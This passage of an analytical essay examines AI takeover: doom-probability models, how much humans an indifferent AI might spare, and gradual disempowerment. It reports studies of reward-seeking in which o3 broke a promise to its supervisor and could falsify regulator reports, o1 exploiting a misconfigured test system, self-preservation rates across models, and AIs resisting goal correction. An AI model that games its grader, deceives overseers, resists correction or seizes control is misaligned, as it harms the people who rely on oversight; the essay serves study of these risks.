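The essential tasks include managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies. If AIs design and build a factory in a week but a human board takes 30 days to approve it, making the AIs a hundred times faster only shortens the process from 37 days to just over 30. Full automation therefore requires AIs to make the high-level decisions too, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that it requires AI takeover. They treat the takeover as irreversible because AI capabilities would grow much faster than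 human ones.

The argument is convincing about why people would hand over decisions, but less so about why they could not take them back. A board could let AIs make every approval but keep the power to dismiss them. Production would hardly slow down as long as the board rarely used that power.

### Four probabilities and five failures

Growiec and Prettner then set out the possible outcomes as a tree with four probabilities:

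- p1: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: it takes over, if it arrives.
- p3: its goals are misaligned from the start, if it takes over.
- p4: it is not corrigible, if its goals start out aligned.

The probability of doom is the sum of the two paths that lead there:

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

For example, if p1 is 80%, p2 is 50%, and p3 and p4 are 10% each, the first path contributes 4% and the second 3.6%, for a total of 7.6%. In this example, failing to correct an AI's goals later is almost as dangerous as failing to get them right at the start, though most of the attention in AI safety goes to the initial goals.

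An AI is corrigible if its goals can be corrected when they prove wrong. Growiec and Prettner think this matters even for an AI that starts out well aligned, because people learn new facts about what is good for them and the AI may rewrite itself or build a successor with different goals. The AI has to accept good changes to its goals and resist bad ones. Growiec and Prettner expect it to resist both by default, since almost any change would make its present goals harder to achieve.

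The tree ends in five failure modes, with different implications for survival.

| Failure mode | What the AI does | How long people survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No concern for people | Uses all resources for something else | They die at once |
| 2. Objective too narrow | Stops supplying something vital that it does not count, such as fresh water | Until it has the technology to do without that good |
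| 3. Objective too wide | Also produces something lethal, such as a new addictive drug | Until it starts producing it, perhaps once the economy is rich enough |
| 4. Side effects of growth | Ignores a danger that rises with consumption | Extinction is certain in the end, but its date is random |
| 5. The AI stops working | Leaves people without the system that ran everything | Uncertain, because they may be able to rebuild |

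The second mode adapts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. If an AI does not count a certain nutrient toward human welfare but cannot yet make food without it, people will get the nutrient anyway. They die when the AI discovers a cheaper process that leaves it out. Growiec and Prettner write total consumption as C1 + C2. Taken literally, this would make the two goods interchangeable, so leaving out C2 would do no harm. The deaths come from a separate assumption that people cannot live without C2.

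In one version of the fourth mode, the yearly risk of extinction is a constant, ε, times the logarithm of consumption. If ε is 0.001 and consumption starts at subsistence and grows 30% a year, the risk is about 0.3% a year after ten years and 3% after a hundred. Humanity would survive for 72 years on average. A corrigible AI would notice the danger and spend more on safety, while an AI with fixed goals might carry on as before.

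### How much extinction risk is worth taking

Growiec and Prettner compare these dangers with the benefits of growth by imagining a benevolent planner who decides whether humanity should develop transformative AI. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without it and might grow at 30% with it, but developing it carries some chance that everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year and gives death a value of zero. The highest risk worth accepting is the one at which both options have the same expected welfare.

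The answer depends on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Log utility corresponds to θ = 1. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gives an acceptable risk of about 45% for log utility and about 0.00001, or one in a hundred thousand, for θ = 2. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of seminar slides from February, repeats both figures and uses θ = 2 as the baseline. The April 2026 version also keeps both but adopts a baseline of θ = 1.5, for which the acceptable risk is 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.)

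The figures differ so much because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. Welfare keeps rising with wealth under log utility, but with θ = 2, someone who consumes C times the subsistence level has a welfare of 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. The paper's tables imply that C starts at about 47,000, which gives a welfare of 0.99998. Unlimited wealth could therefore add only 0.00002, while extinction would take away nearly everything.

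But 47,000 times subsistence is an implausible starting point, because it means an income of about $34 million a year if subsistence costs $2 a day. The last column of the table applies the same formulas to people who start at ten times subsistence.

| Risk aversion θ | Ceiling on utility | Acceptable extinction risk, starting at 47,000 times subsistence | Acceptable extinction risk, starting at 10 times subsistence |
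|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | None | 45% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001% | 5.5% |

The planner's extreme caution therefore comes partly from assuming that people are already about as well off as they could ever be. Without that assumption, a more risk-averse planner still accepts less risk, but neither 45% nor 0.001% is a reliable guide to policy.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. By this measure, people are better off with an eighth of what a perfectly aligned AI could give them and no risk than with all of it and a one in ten chance of dying at the start.

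### Outcomes missing from the tree

Every path in Growiec and Prettner's tree that includes a takeover ends in either doom or "cornucopia", their term for lasting abundance under a well-aligned AI. The tree has no branch for an AI that looks after people fairly well forever but neglects some of what they value. Their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a comfortable life without influence would count as doom. Their welfare calculations give doom a value of zero, as if everyone had died.

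Adding the missing branch would change the results a lot. Suppose that in the bad outcome, AIs take over and keep all the gains from growth, while people go on consuming what they consume today. The human share would fall towards zero. Using Growiec and Prettner's formulas with θ = 2, the planner would accept a 59% chance of this outcome in exchange for a 41% chance of cornucopia. With θ = 1.5 the acceptable chance is 73%, and with log utility it is 94%. These figures don't depend on how rich people are at the start, but they assume that people value only consumption. Anyone who also cares about influence would accept a smaller chance of the bad outcome.

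Growiec and Prettner give three reasons to expect no stable middle ground. First, human welfare can be specified wrongly in many ways and correctly in only one. Second, people cannot learn from their mistakes after a takeover, because the AI will not let anyone reprogram it. Third, if energy is limited, an AI that wants it for other purposes will eventually take what people need. These are good reasons to expect errors, but they do not show that every error is fatal. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a partial outcome can last if the goods left out of the AI's objective have a high enough minimum level.

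The paper itself describes outcomes that fit neither ending. An AI that counts everything people value must still decide how to add up the welfare of different people. If it maximises the total, it may create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximises the average, it may want fewer people, and the paper mentions birth control and killing as ways to reduce the population. An AI that cares only about the worst-off would redistribute until everyone had the same. Growiec and Prettner accept that many people could fare badly under any of these approaches, even though the AI's goals are aligned in principle.

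The tree also treats "the AI" as a single decision-maker. Growiec and Prettner argue that software, unlike human minds, can copy itself at no cost onto all available hardware. Even if several AIs appeared at once, small differences in ability would grow as each improved itself, until one dominated. They therefore expect no lasting variety of goals among AIs. But rivals can copy themselves too, so the argument holds only if the leader pulls ahead faster than others can catch up or join forces against it. The model assumes this possibility rather than showing that it would happen.

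They add in a footnote that a lasting balance of power between AIs would also be bad for people, and cite Korinek and Stiglitz's work on competition for resources. But that work does not settle what would happen if some of the AIs were favourable to humans and used their resources to protect people.

### Whether training instils a proxy

So far, we have assumed that the AI has whatever objective its designers gave it. In practice, developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The scores are a proxy for what the developers want, and a model might learn to pursue the scores themselves.

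It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to please its grader acts the same as one that aims to help people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of computer code while users prefer another, equally effective style, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

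The researchers put the beliefs in documents because a model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They contrasted the grader with another party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. In early trials without this contrast, the method failed to identify whom a model was trying to please.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased during training. Its preferences changed much less when the documents left out the grader and set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another.

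In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
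|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the grader didn't. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. It usually identified whom a model had learned to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. In a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, the average effect of beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The main result, the increase during o3's training, was clear on some tests but mixed on two others, and all the tests involved coding or similar tasks.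 The study shows that training can instil a proxy, but it does not show how such a model would treat people if it ran an economy.

A model that pursues its grader's approval would inherit the grader's picture of human welfare, including its omissions. After a takeover, there might be no grader left to please, or the AI might seize the grading process and reward itself, which could lead to the fifth failure mode. Reward-seeking could also undermine repeated attempts to correct an AI's objective. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. People could then correct the objective many times, and see better behaviour each time, without changing what the AI was pursuing.

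## AIs that care about humans only a little

An AI that understands perfectly what people want may still care very little about it and spend nearly everything on its own projects. Whether people could live well on the rest depends on how rich the economy is and how large a share an AI that cares only a little would leave them.

### From a small weight to a share of output

Suppose an AI controls all output and divides it between human consumption, h, and its own ends, x, so that h + x = 1. It puts a weight ε on people and 1 − ε on its own ends. Both uses have diminishing returns of strength a, which means that each time the amount doubles, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 2^a. The AI maximises

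ε h^(1 − a) / (1 − a) + (1 − ε) x^(1 − a) / (1 − a),

with log h and log x as the two terms when a = 1. One more unit for people adds ε / h^a to this total, and one more unit for the AI's own ends adds (1 − ε) / x^a. If these differed, the AI could do better by moving a little output to the more valuable use. It therefore chooses the split at which they are equal:

h / x = (ε / (1 − ε))^(1/a)

If an AI gives people a weight of 1 in 10,000, they get about 1% of output when a is 2, 0.01% when a is 1, and one part in 100 million when a is 0.5. With linear returns (a = 0) they get nothing, because the AI always values a unit spent on itself 9,999 times as much as a unit spent on people.

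This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what weight or curvature an AI in charge of an economy would have. The curvature can easily matter more than the weight. An AI with a weight of 1 in 1,000,000 and a curvature of a = 2 would give people ten times as much as an AI with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and a = 1.

The formula also assumes that returns diminish equally fast for both uses. An AI might instead value each extra paperclip as much as the last, while also wanting people to be comfortable. Suppose it maximises w log h + x, where h is what people get, x is what goes to paperclips, and w is the weight it gives to people's comfort, with all amounts measured per person in multiples of subsistence. People then get w, provided output exceeds w. If w is 10, they get ten times subsistence whether output is 100 or 10,000, but their share falls from 10% to 0.1%. If w is 0.5, they get half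 of what they need to subsist and starve, however rich the AI becomes.

### What a small share is worth

Suppose total output is 10,000 times subsistence per person, or $7.3 million a year if subsistence costs $2 a day. World output is now roughly $14,000 a year per person, about 19 times subsistence, and at 30% growth a year it would reach 10,000 times subsistence in about 24 years. The table shows what an AI with a weight of 1 in 10,000 would leave people at that level of output, where C is consumption per person in multiples of subsistence.

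| Strength of diminishing returns (a) | Human share | C | Welfare as 1 − 1/C | Welfare as log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People get everything | 100% | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | People starve | People starve |
| 0 (linear) | 0% | 0 | People starve | People starve |

With a 1% share, people live on the equivalent of $73,000 a year. Under the first measure of welfare, Growiec and Prettner's θ = 2 case, losing the other 99% of the economy lowers their welfare by about 1%. Under log utility it lowers their welfare by half, because going from 100 to 10,000 times subsistence adds as much welfare as going from bare subsistence to 100 times. A 0.01% share is just enough for everyone to subsist if it is divided equally.

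The same shares would be deadly in an economy the size of today's. People would need about 5% of output just to subsist, so most would starve even with a 1% share. To keep everyone at subsistence, an AI with a = 2 would have to give people a weight of about 0.3%, which is 30 times the weight in the table. In the richer economy, the same AI would need to give them a weight of only one in 100 million.

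### Why sparing people would be cheap

If AIs go on to use resources beyond Earth, a minute fraction of what they own could keep everyone alive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a long comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Ryan Greenblatt developed it in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). It has five premises:

1. AIs that control Earth will be able to reach vastly greater resources elsewhere.
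2. Keeping people alive costs a tiny fraction of those resources.
3. The AIs want people to live at least enough to pay that much.
4. They act on wants this small.
5. Nothing they want more strongly requires people to die.

Human bodies use a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output (πr² / 4πd², where r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun). At 100 watts each, the bodies of everyone alive use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes a good deal more.

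Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for the AIs of keeping people alive would be delay. Industry growing at full speed might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, so the AIs would have to slow down for people to survive. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a year, and probably less than a month. Expansion into space could continue for billions of years, so the AIs would lose well under one billionth of what they eventually get. Christiano similarly guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

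How people would live depends on how much of its resources an AI uses to keep them alive. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than keeping people in shelters on a ruined planet, and uploading them (scanning their brains and running them as software) might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cares very little about humans might well choose an option that takes less. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

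Christiano supports the third premise by pointing to how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways they might come to care a little about the civilisation that created them.

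Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both their own concern and payments from others who care about people. If they do, Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough. For instance, human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work, and AIs might have the same failing. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

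Even so, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs seize power, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Of those 25 percentage points, 15 come from industrial expansion, 4 from AIs that want people dead, and about 5 from the takeover itself, when killing people might help AIs win or keep power. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these numbers are best read as guesses.

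A small concern for people can be enough to keep them alive even with linear returns, as a reader's reply to Greenblatt's notes illustrates. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it spares them. But it gains a hundred times as much from using a star as from giving it away, so it never gives people one, and they get hardly anything beyond survival. The reader thinks AIs have only a 10–15% chance of caring even this much. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to about 10%.

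### While Earth is all the AIs have

Sparing people would take a small share of what the AIs will own later but a large share of what they have at first, because they start with only Earth and people occupy a lot of it. Suppose that leaving room for people halves the resources an AI starts with, and that those resources grow at 30% a year. They double every 2.6 years, so an AI with no rivals would be set back by 2.6 years, which is almost nothing over billions of years. But if an AI had an otherwise equal rival that left people no room, it would always have half as much as that rival and would probably lose if they fought.

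Christiano considers a race between AIs for resources the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Getting ahead by a few days gains the AIs very little as a group, but it could gain one of them a much larger share. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, and thinks one AI might quickly gain a decisive lead. That would remove the race, but Soares has two other reasons to expect an indifferent AI to kill people early. The first is that living things contain energy an AI could burn, although he roughly estimates that it equals only about ten days of sunlight on the same area. The second, more serious reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them forever.

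Christiano replies that a powerful AI could make itself safe from people using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion adds that guarding each person with several AIs would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. These replies are convincing for an AI that already dominates the world, but much less so for a weaker AI that is still fighting for control. Both Christiano and Greenblatt expect weaker AIs to have more reason to kill people.

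An impatient AI would also lose more from delay. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, it loses about 0.4% of what it hopes to gain with a month's delay, which is about four million times as large as a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal, so the AIs that do take over may be mostly patient.

### Caring about something other than people

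An AI might care a little about something that resembles people without wanting what people want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like this, but expects it to build an optimised imitation of humanity rather than keep people as they are. He compares this to people who try to preserve nature but then change it deeply, perhaps to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, people are very fond of pugs but have bred them until many can hardly breathe. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines a worse outcome, in which crude simulated humans praise the AI all day.

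Greenblatt agrees that AIs might acquire odd preferences about people, because people feature heavily in their training. But Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably settle on less specific goals after reflecting on its values, and gives an 8% chance that an AI would actively want to do something to people that kills many of them.

Soares and Christiano disagree partly about what an AI that cares a little about humans would care about. If it cares about what people choose, it can give them their small share of resources and let them spend it as they like. It does not need a theory of human welfare, and people can correct their own mistakes. If it cares instead about its own picture of a happy human, even a generous share may do people no good. Neither Soares nor Christiano has evidence that settles which kind of concern is more likely, since both argue mainly from analogies with human preferences.

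### Why indifferent AIs give no small gifts

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), someone asks the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, and he says no. Arnault has about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that as Earth's share of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounds the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for light to reach Earth, but it would lose the energy that passed through, and an AI that does not care about people would get nothing in return. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only a little over two billion of them, and any particular request would probably not be among them.

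Yudkowsky is answering people who think AIs will leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. His argument refutes that claim, but Christiano and Greenblatt do not rely on it. Both sides accept that an AI with no concern for people would take the sunlight unless someone made it worthwhile not to. Yudkowsky also accepts that 800 gigawatts would keep human bodies running if an AI wanted that. The two sides disagree about how likely AIs are to want this. Soares thinks making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano could see the chance that an AI cares a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

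Yudkowsky also argues that training would lead AIs to take so much. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for this produces AIs that do not give up. For example, during a hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start. It discovered a misconfigured part of the test system, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from the logs. An AI trained in this way might have goals with a hundred parts, and if even one part had no limit, the AI could always do a little better with more energy.

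This is a good reason to expect AIs to take nearly everything, but a weaker reason to expect them to take the last billionth. The AI in the earlier example wants unlimited paperclips but still gives people ten times what they need to subsist, because another part of its goals concerns them. People might live quite well if one of Yudkowsky's hundred parts were an accurate concern for them, but would get nothing if none were. Training an AI to be tenacious does not by itself determine whether its goals include that concern.

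### How language models value people and AIs

Researchers have tried to measure how existing language models weigh people against AIs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to name the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair to them in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

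Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

Mazeika and colleagues worked out exchange rates by varying the quantity N of each good and fitting a curve of the form s log N + b. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

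Exchange rates like these are a poor guide to the share people would get. With a logarithm, the a = 1 case from the start of this section, an AI divides its spending in proportion to s. The exchange rate also depends on b, which doesn't affect the division, so two groups with the same s and different b would get the same spending even if the exchange rate between them were ten to one. Exchange rates can also make a mild preference look extreme. If s is 0.2 for both groups and σ is 1, a model that picks the Japanese life over the American one only 63% of the time has an exchange rate of ten to one.

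Forced-choice studies of AI preferences let a model answer only "A" or "B", even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the additional options of saying that they had no preference or that it depends. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the preferences found in forced-choice studies may therefore exist only because the models had to choose.

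The answers also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, but asked for the choice as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across tasks, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings were especially unstable for human lives and for the model's own survival. In a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings. If a model's concern for people varies this much with the task, the model may not have a single weight ε to measure.

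A stated preference may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven models had consistent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to estimate them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Entries written for an outcome the model liked beat entries for one it disliked 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

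The outcomes in that experiment concerned countries, religions, animals and policies, not AIs, and preferences could affect a model's behavior in ways other than improving its prose. When the outcome at stake was generically harmful, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman therefore give some reason to doubt that an alarming exchange rate would guide a model's actions, but no reason to doubt that a model's actions can depend on their consequences.

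In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) told 12 models that they were androids and gave them dilemmas based on a video game. When a model could save a human by sacrificing an android, it did so 94–100% of the time. GPT-4o did so every time, although it had valued other AIs above some people in Mazeika and colleagues' test. But 7 of the 12 models mostly refused to shoot another android to get information that would protect people. GPT-4o agreed only 23% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5%. Reluctance to kill directly, which people also show in similar dilemmas, might explain these refusals better than a high regard for androids.

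*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the *Utility Engineering* researchers, finds that models behave as though they have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious, and try to end bad experiences when they can. If later AIs are similar, their own comfort could also compete with human consumption for resources.

*SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 models for self-preservation, giving them tools and conversations of up to 20 turns with a simulated person. The models protected themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the outcome the scenario called for never happened. The self-preservation rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was at 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. An economy run by many such models could therefore contain AIs with very different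 priorities, even if one company had built them all.

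## Obedient AIs and the gradual loss of human influence

Suppose that no AI has projects of its own. Every AI does what its owner or operator asks, and none of them lies, steals or seeks power. A retailer asks its AI to cut costs, so the AI replaces the last human buyers. A ministry asks its AI to speed up planning decisions, so the AI drops the public hearings. Each request is reasonable, but after enough of them people may have no jobs, no hearings and little means of changing anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society could stop serving people in this way even if every AI in it is obedient. Their argument for gradual disempowerment comes down to four premises:

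1. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people.
2. AIs will outcompete people in most of the roles that made people necessary.
3. Organisations and countries that keep people in those roles will lose to those that do not.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose influence over all three, and perhaps the means of living as well.

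### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions just by being needed. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because an employer needs their work. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

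But being needed has often given people little protection. Slave owners needed slaves, and North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers. States also look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have committed atrocities while depending on people. They claim only that this dependence limited the harm, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. Pensioners are a harder case for this argument because voting protects them. But a vote counts only if officials, police and soldiers respect the result, and until now those have all been people. Pensions show that voting can protect people who have stopped working, but not that it would still do so if nobody worked.

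Factors other than AIs' greater ability also support the second premise. A company can copy an AI in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for people, but face few such rules for AIs. If students expect AIs to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so AIs will take it over sooner.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that AIs will do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions, but argues that this could be good for people. Human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get people more of what they want than they could themselves. This is a fair objection to treating every handover of control as a loss. Letting a surgeon operate, for example, can give a patient more control over a disease. But the patient can choose another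 surgeon, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about what happens when people can no longer make that kind of choice.

### From taxing workers to taxing AIs

Davidson expects people to live on capital and tax revenue once their wages disappear. Kulveit replies that people would then rely more heavily on the state to enforce property rights and collect those taxes, so the argument about the state is central.

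A modern state depends on its citizens for revenue. If schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and leads the child to pay $400,000 more in tax later, even a government that cares only about its budget gains $250,000. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments, and Kulveit and colleagues think this investment helped both become democracies two generations later.

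AIs then take over most paid work, and the government taxes their profits instead of people's wages. The school still costs $150,000 but brings in no extra tax. The government might keep it open because voters want it or because ministers care about children, but closing it and building a power station for data centres would now be better for the budget.

Citizens also lose the power they get from refusing to work. If a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a month-long general strike costs it about 6.7% of a year's revenue in those taxes alone. At 5%, the same strike costs it about 0.4%. Protesters have less leverage as well. A government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot treat them or their families too badly, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. AIs could do their work without refusing, and could help the state predict unrest and stop it early.

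Finally, AIs may draft laws and interpret them in court. People would still formally have rights, but the law might become so complex that they would need an AI to tell them what those rights were. Elections could continue, with the winning politicians asking an AI what to do and signing what it wrote.

None of these steps requires an AI to disobey the government. Each one removes a reason to listen to citizens, though it doesn't create a reason to harm them.

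### What oil states suggest

Some states already get much of their money from rents on oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the argument with these states, where citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics and the state can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

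Several countries fit this description. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates do not tax wages, and ruling families govern all three. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979.

Others do not fit it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana is stronger evidence against the argument, because it found diamonds soon after independence and came to rely on them for much of its revenue. It has held multi-party elections ever since, and its ruling party handed over power when it lost in 2024. A state can therefore rely largely on resource revenue and still answer to voters. The existence of oil-rich autocracies does not prove that oil made them autocratic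 either, since some were autocratic before they had any.

The Gulf states also complicate the first premise. Their economies depend heavily on foreigners, who do most of the private-sector work but have far fewer rights than citizens, who are less necessary. An employer can send a foreign worker home and hire another. Workers have leverage when they are hard to replace, and AIs would make nearly everyone easy to replace.

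Oil states are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because even the richest needs human engineers, officials and guards. Their record suggests that a state's source of revenue matters, but institutions built before the oil revenue arrived can matter as much. That would be a reason to strengthen such institutions while people are still needed.

### Comfort without influence

The argument so far is mainly about influence, since it gives a reason to expect that states and companies will depend less on people. People with little influence can still live well. Citizens of Qatar have little say in how their country is run, but most of them live very well. Whether people live badly after losing influence depends on how rich the economy is and how much those in control care about them, as it does with AIs that care only a little.

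One might go further and say that most people have nothing to lose, because they have no influence now. A nurse in Leeds cannot change the price of bread, the result of a general election or the direction of medical research, and new technologies arrive whether or not she wants them. She may still be happy, because she cares more about her family, friends and work than about steering civilisation. If so, it might make little difference to her whether distant officials are human or AI. Kulveit and colleagues take an example from Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy, which lost its power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Many of its descendants still live comfortably, with better medicine than their ancestors had.

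This is a good reason not to equate the loss of influence with misery, but it leaves out the protection people get as a group. The nurse cannot raise nurses' pay by herself, but hospitals have to compete for nurses, and politicians fear losing millions of votes. She benefits from both without doing anything. If hospitals no longer needed nurses and politicians no longer needed voters, she would lose that protection, even though her personal influence was always close to zero.

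The loss of influence matters for welfare mainly because it makes mistakes hard to correct. People might live well for decades under AI-run institutions, but if food prices then began to rise, they could not stop the rise by striking, voting or revolting. Their comfort would therefore be insecure, but to conclude that they would lose it, we would also need a reason why institutions would take what people live on.

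### The production web

One such reason comes from Critch and Krueger's scenario, in which AI-run companies sustain an economy without people. In a 2023 taxonomy of risks to society, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and Stuart Russell call such an economy a "production web" and describe how competition could create it. Companies automate their internal work because this makes them faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster too.

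Suppose a steel company needs ore. One mine has a human manager who takes three days to sign a contract, and another has an AI that signs within a second. The steel company buys from the second mine and sells its steel to an automated robot maker, which sells robots to the mine. Once enough companies trade like this, they form a closed loop that can grow without human workers or customers. No company in the loop loses money if the air becomes hard to breathe. People keep failing to agree on when to slow down, and the loop eventually does them serious harm.

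In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AIs in a way that leads to extinction, in addition to the danger from other causes. He expected most of the risk from ceding control to fall between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and the production web scenario does not by itself support such a high number.

A loop that needs no human workers or customers may still have human owners. Davidson objects that competition pushes companies to remove human labour and supervision, but gives them no reason to let AIs keep the money. Owners could let the AIs earn as much as possible without ever checking on them, and collect the profits at the end. If the owners want clean air, they can pay for it out of those profits or vote for a government that requires it.

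Kulveit answers that collecting money in someone's name does not give that person control of it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say over customs and cannot spend the proceeds. In the thirteenth century he had considerable say and could spend them. A reader of the exchange points out that British kings did not lose these powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The example therefore shows that a title can long outlast the power that went with it, but it does not show that owners would lose their power without noticing.

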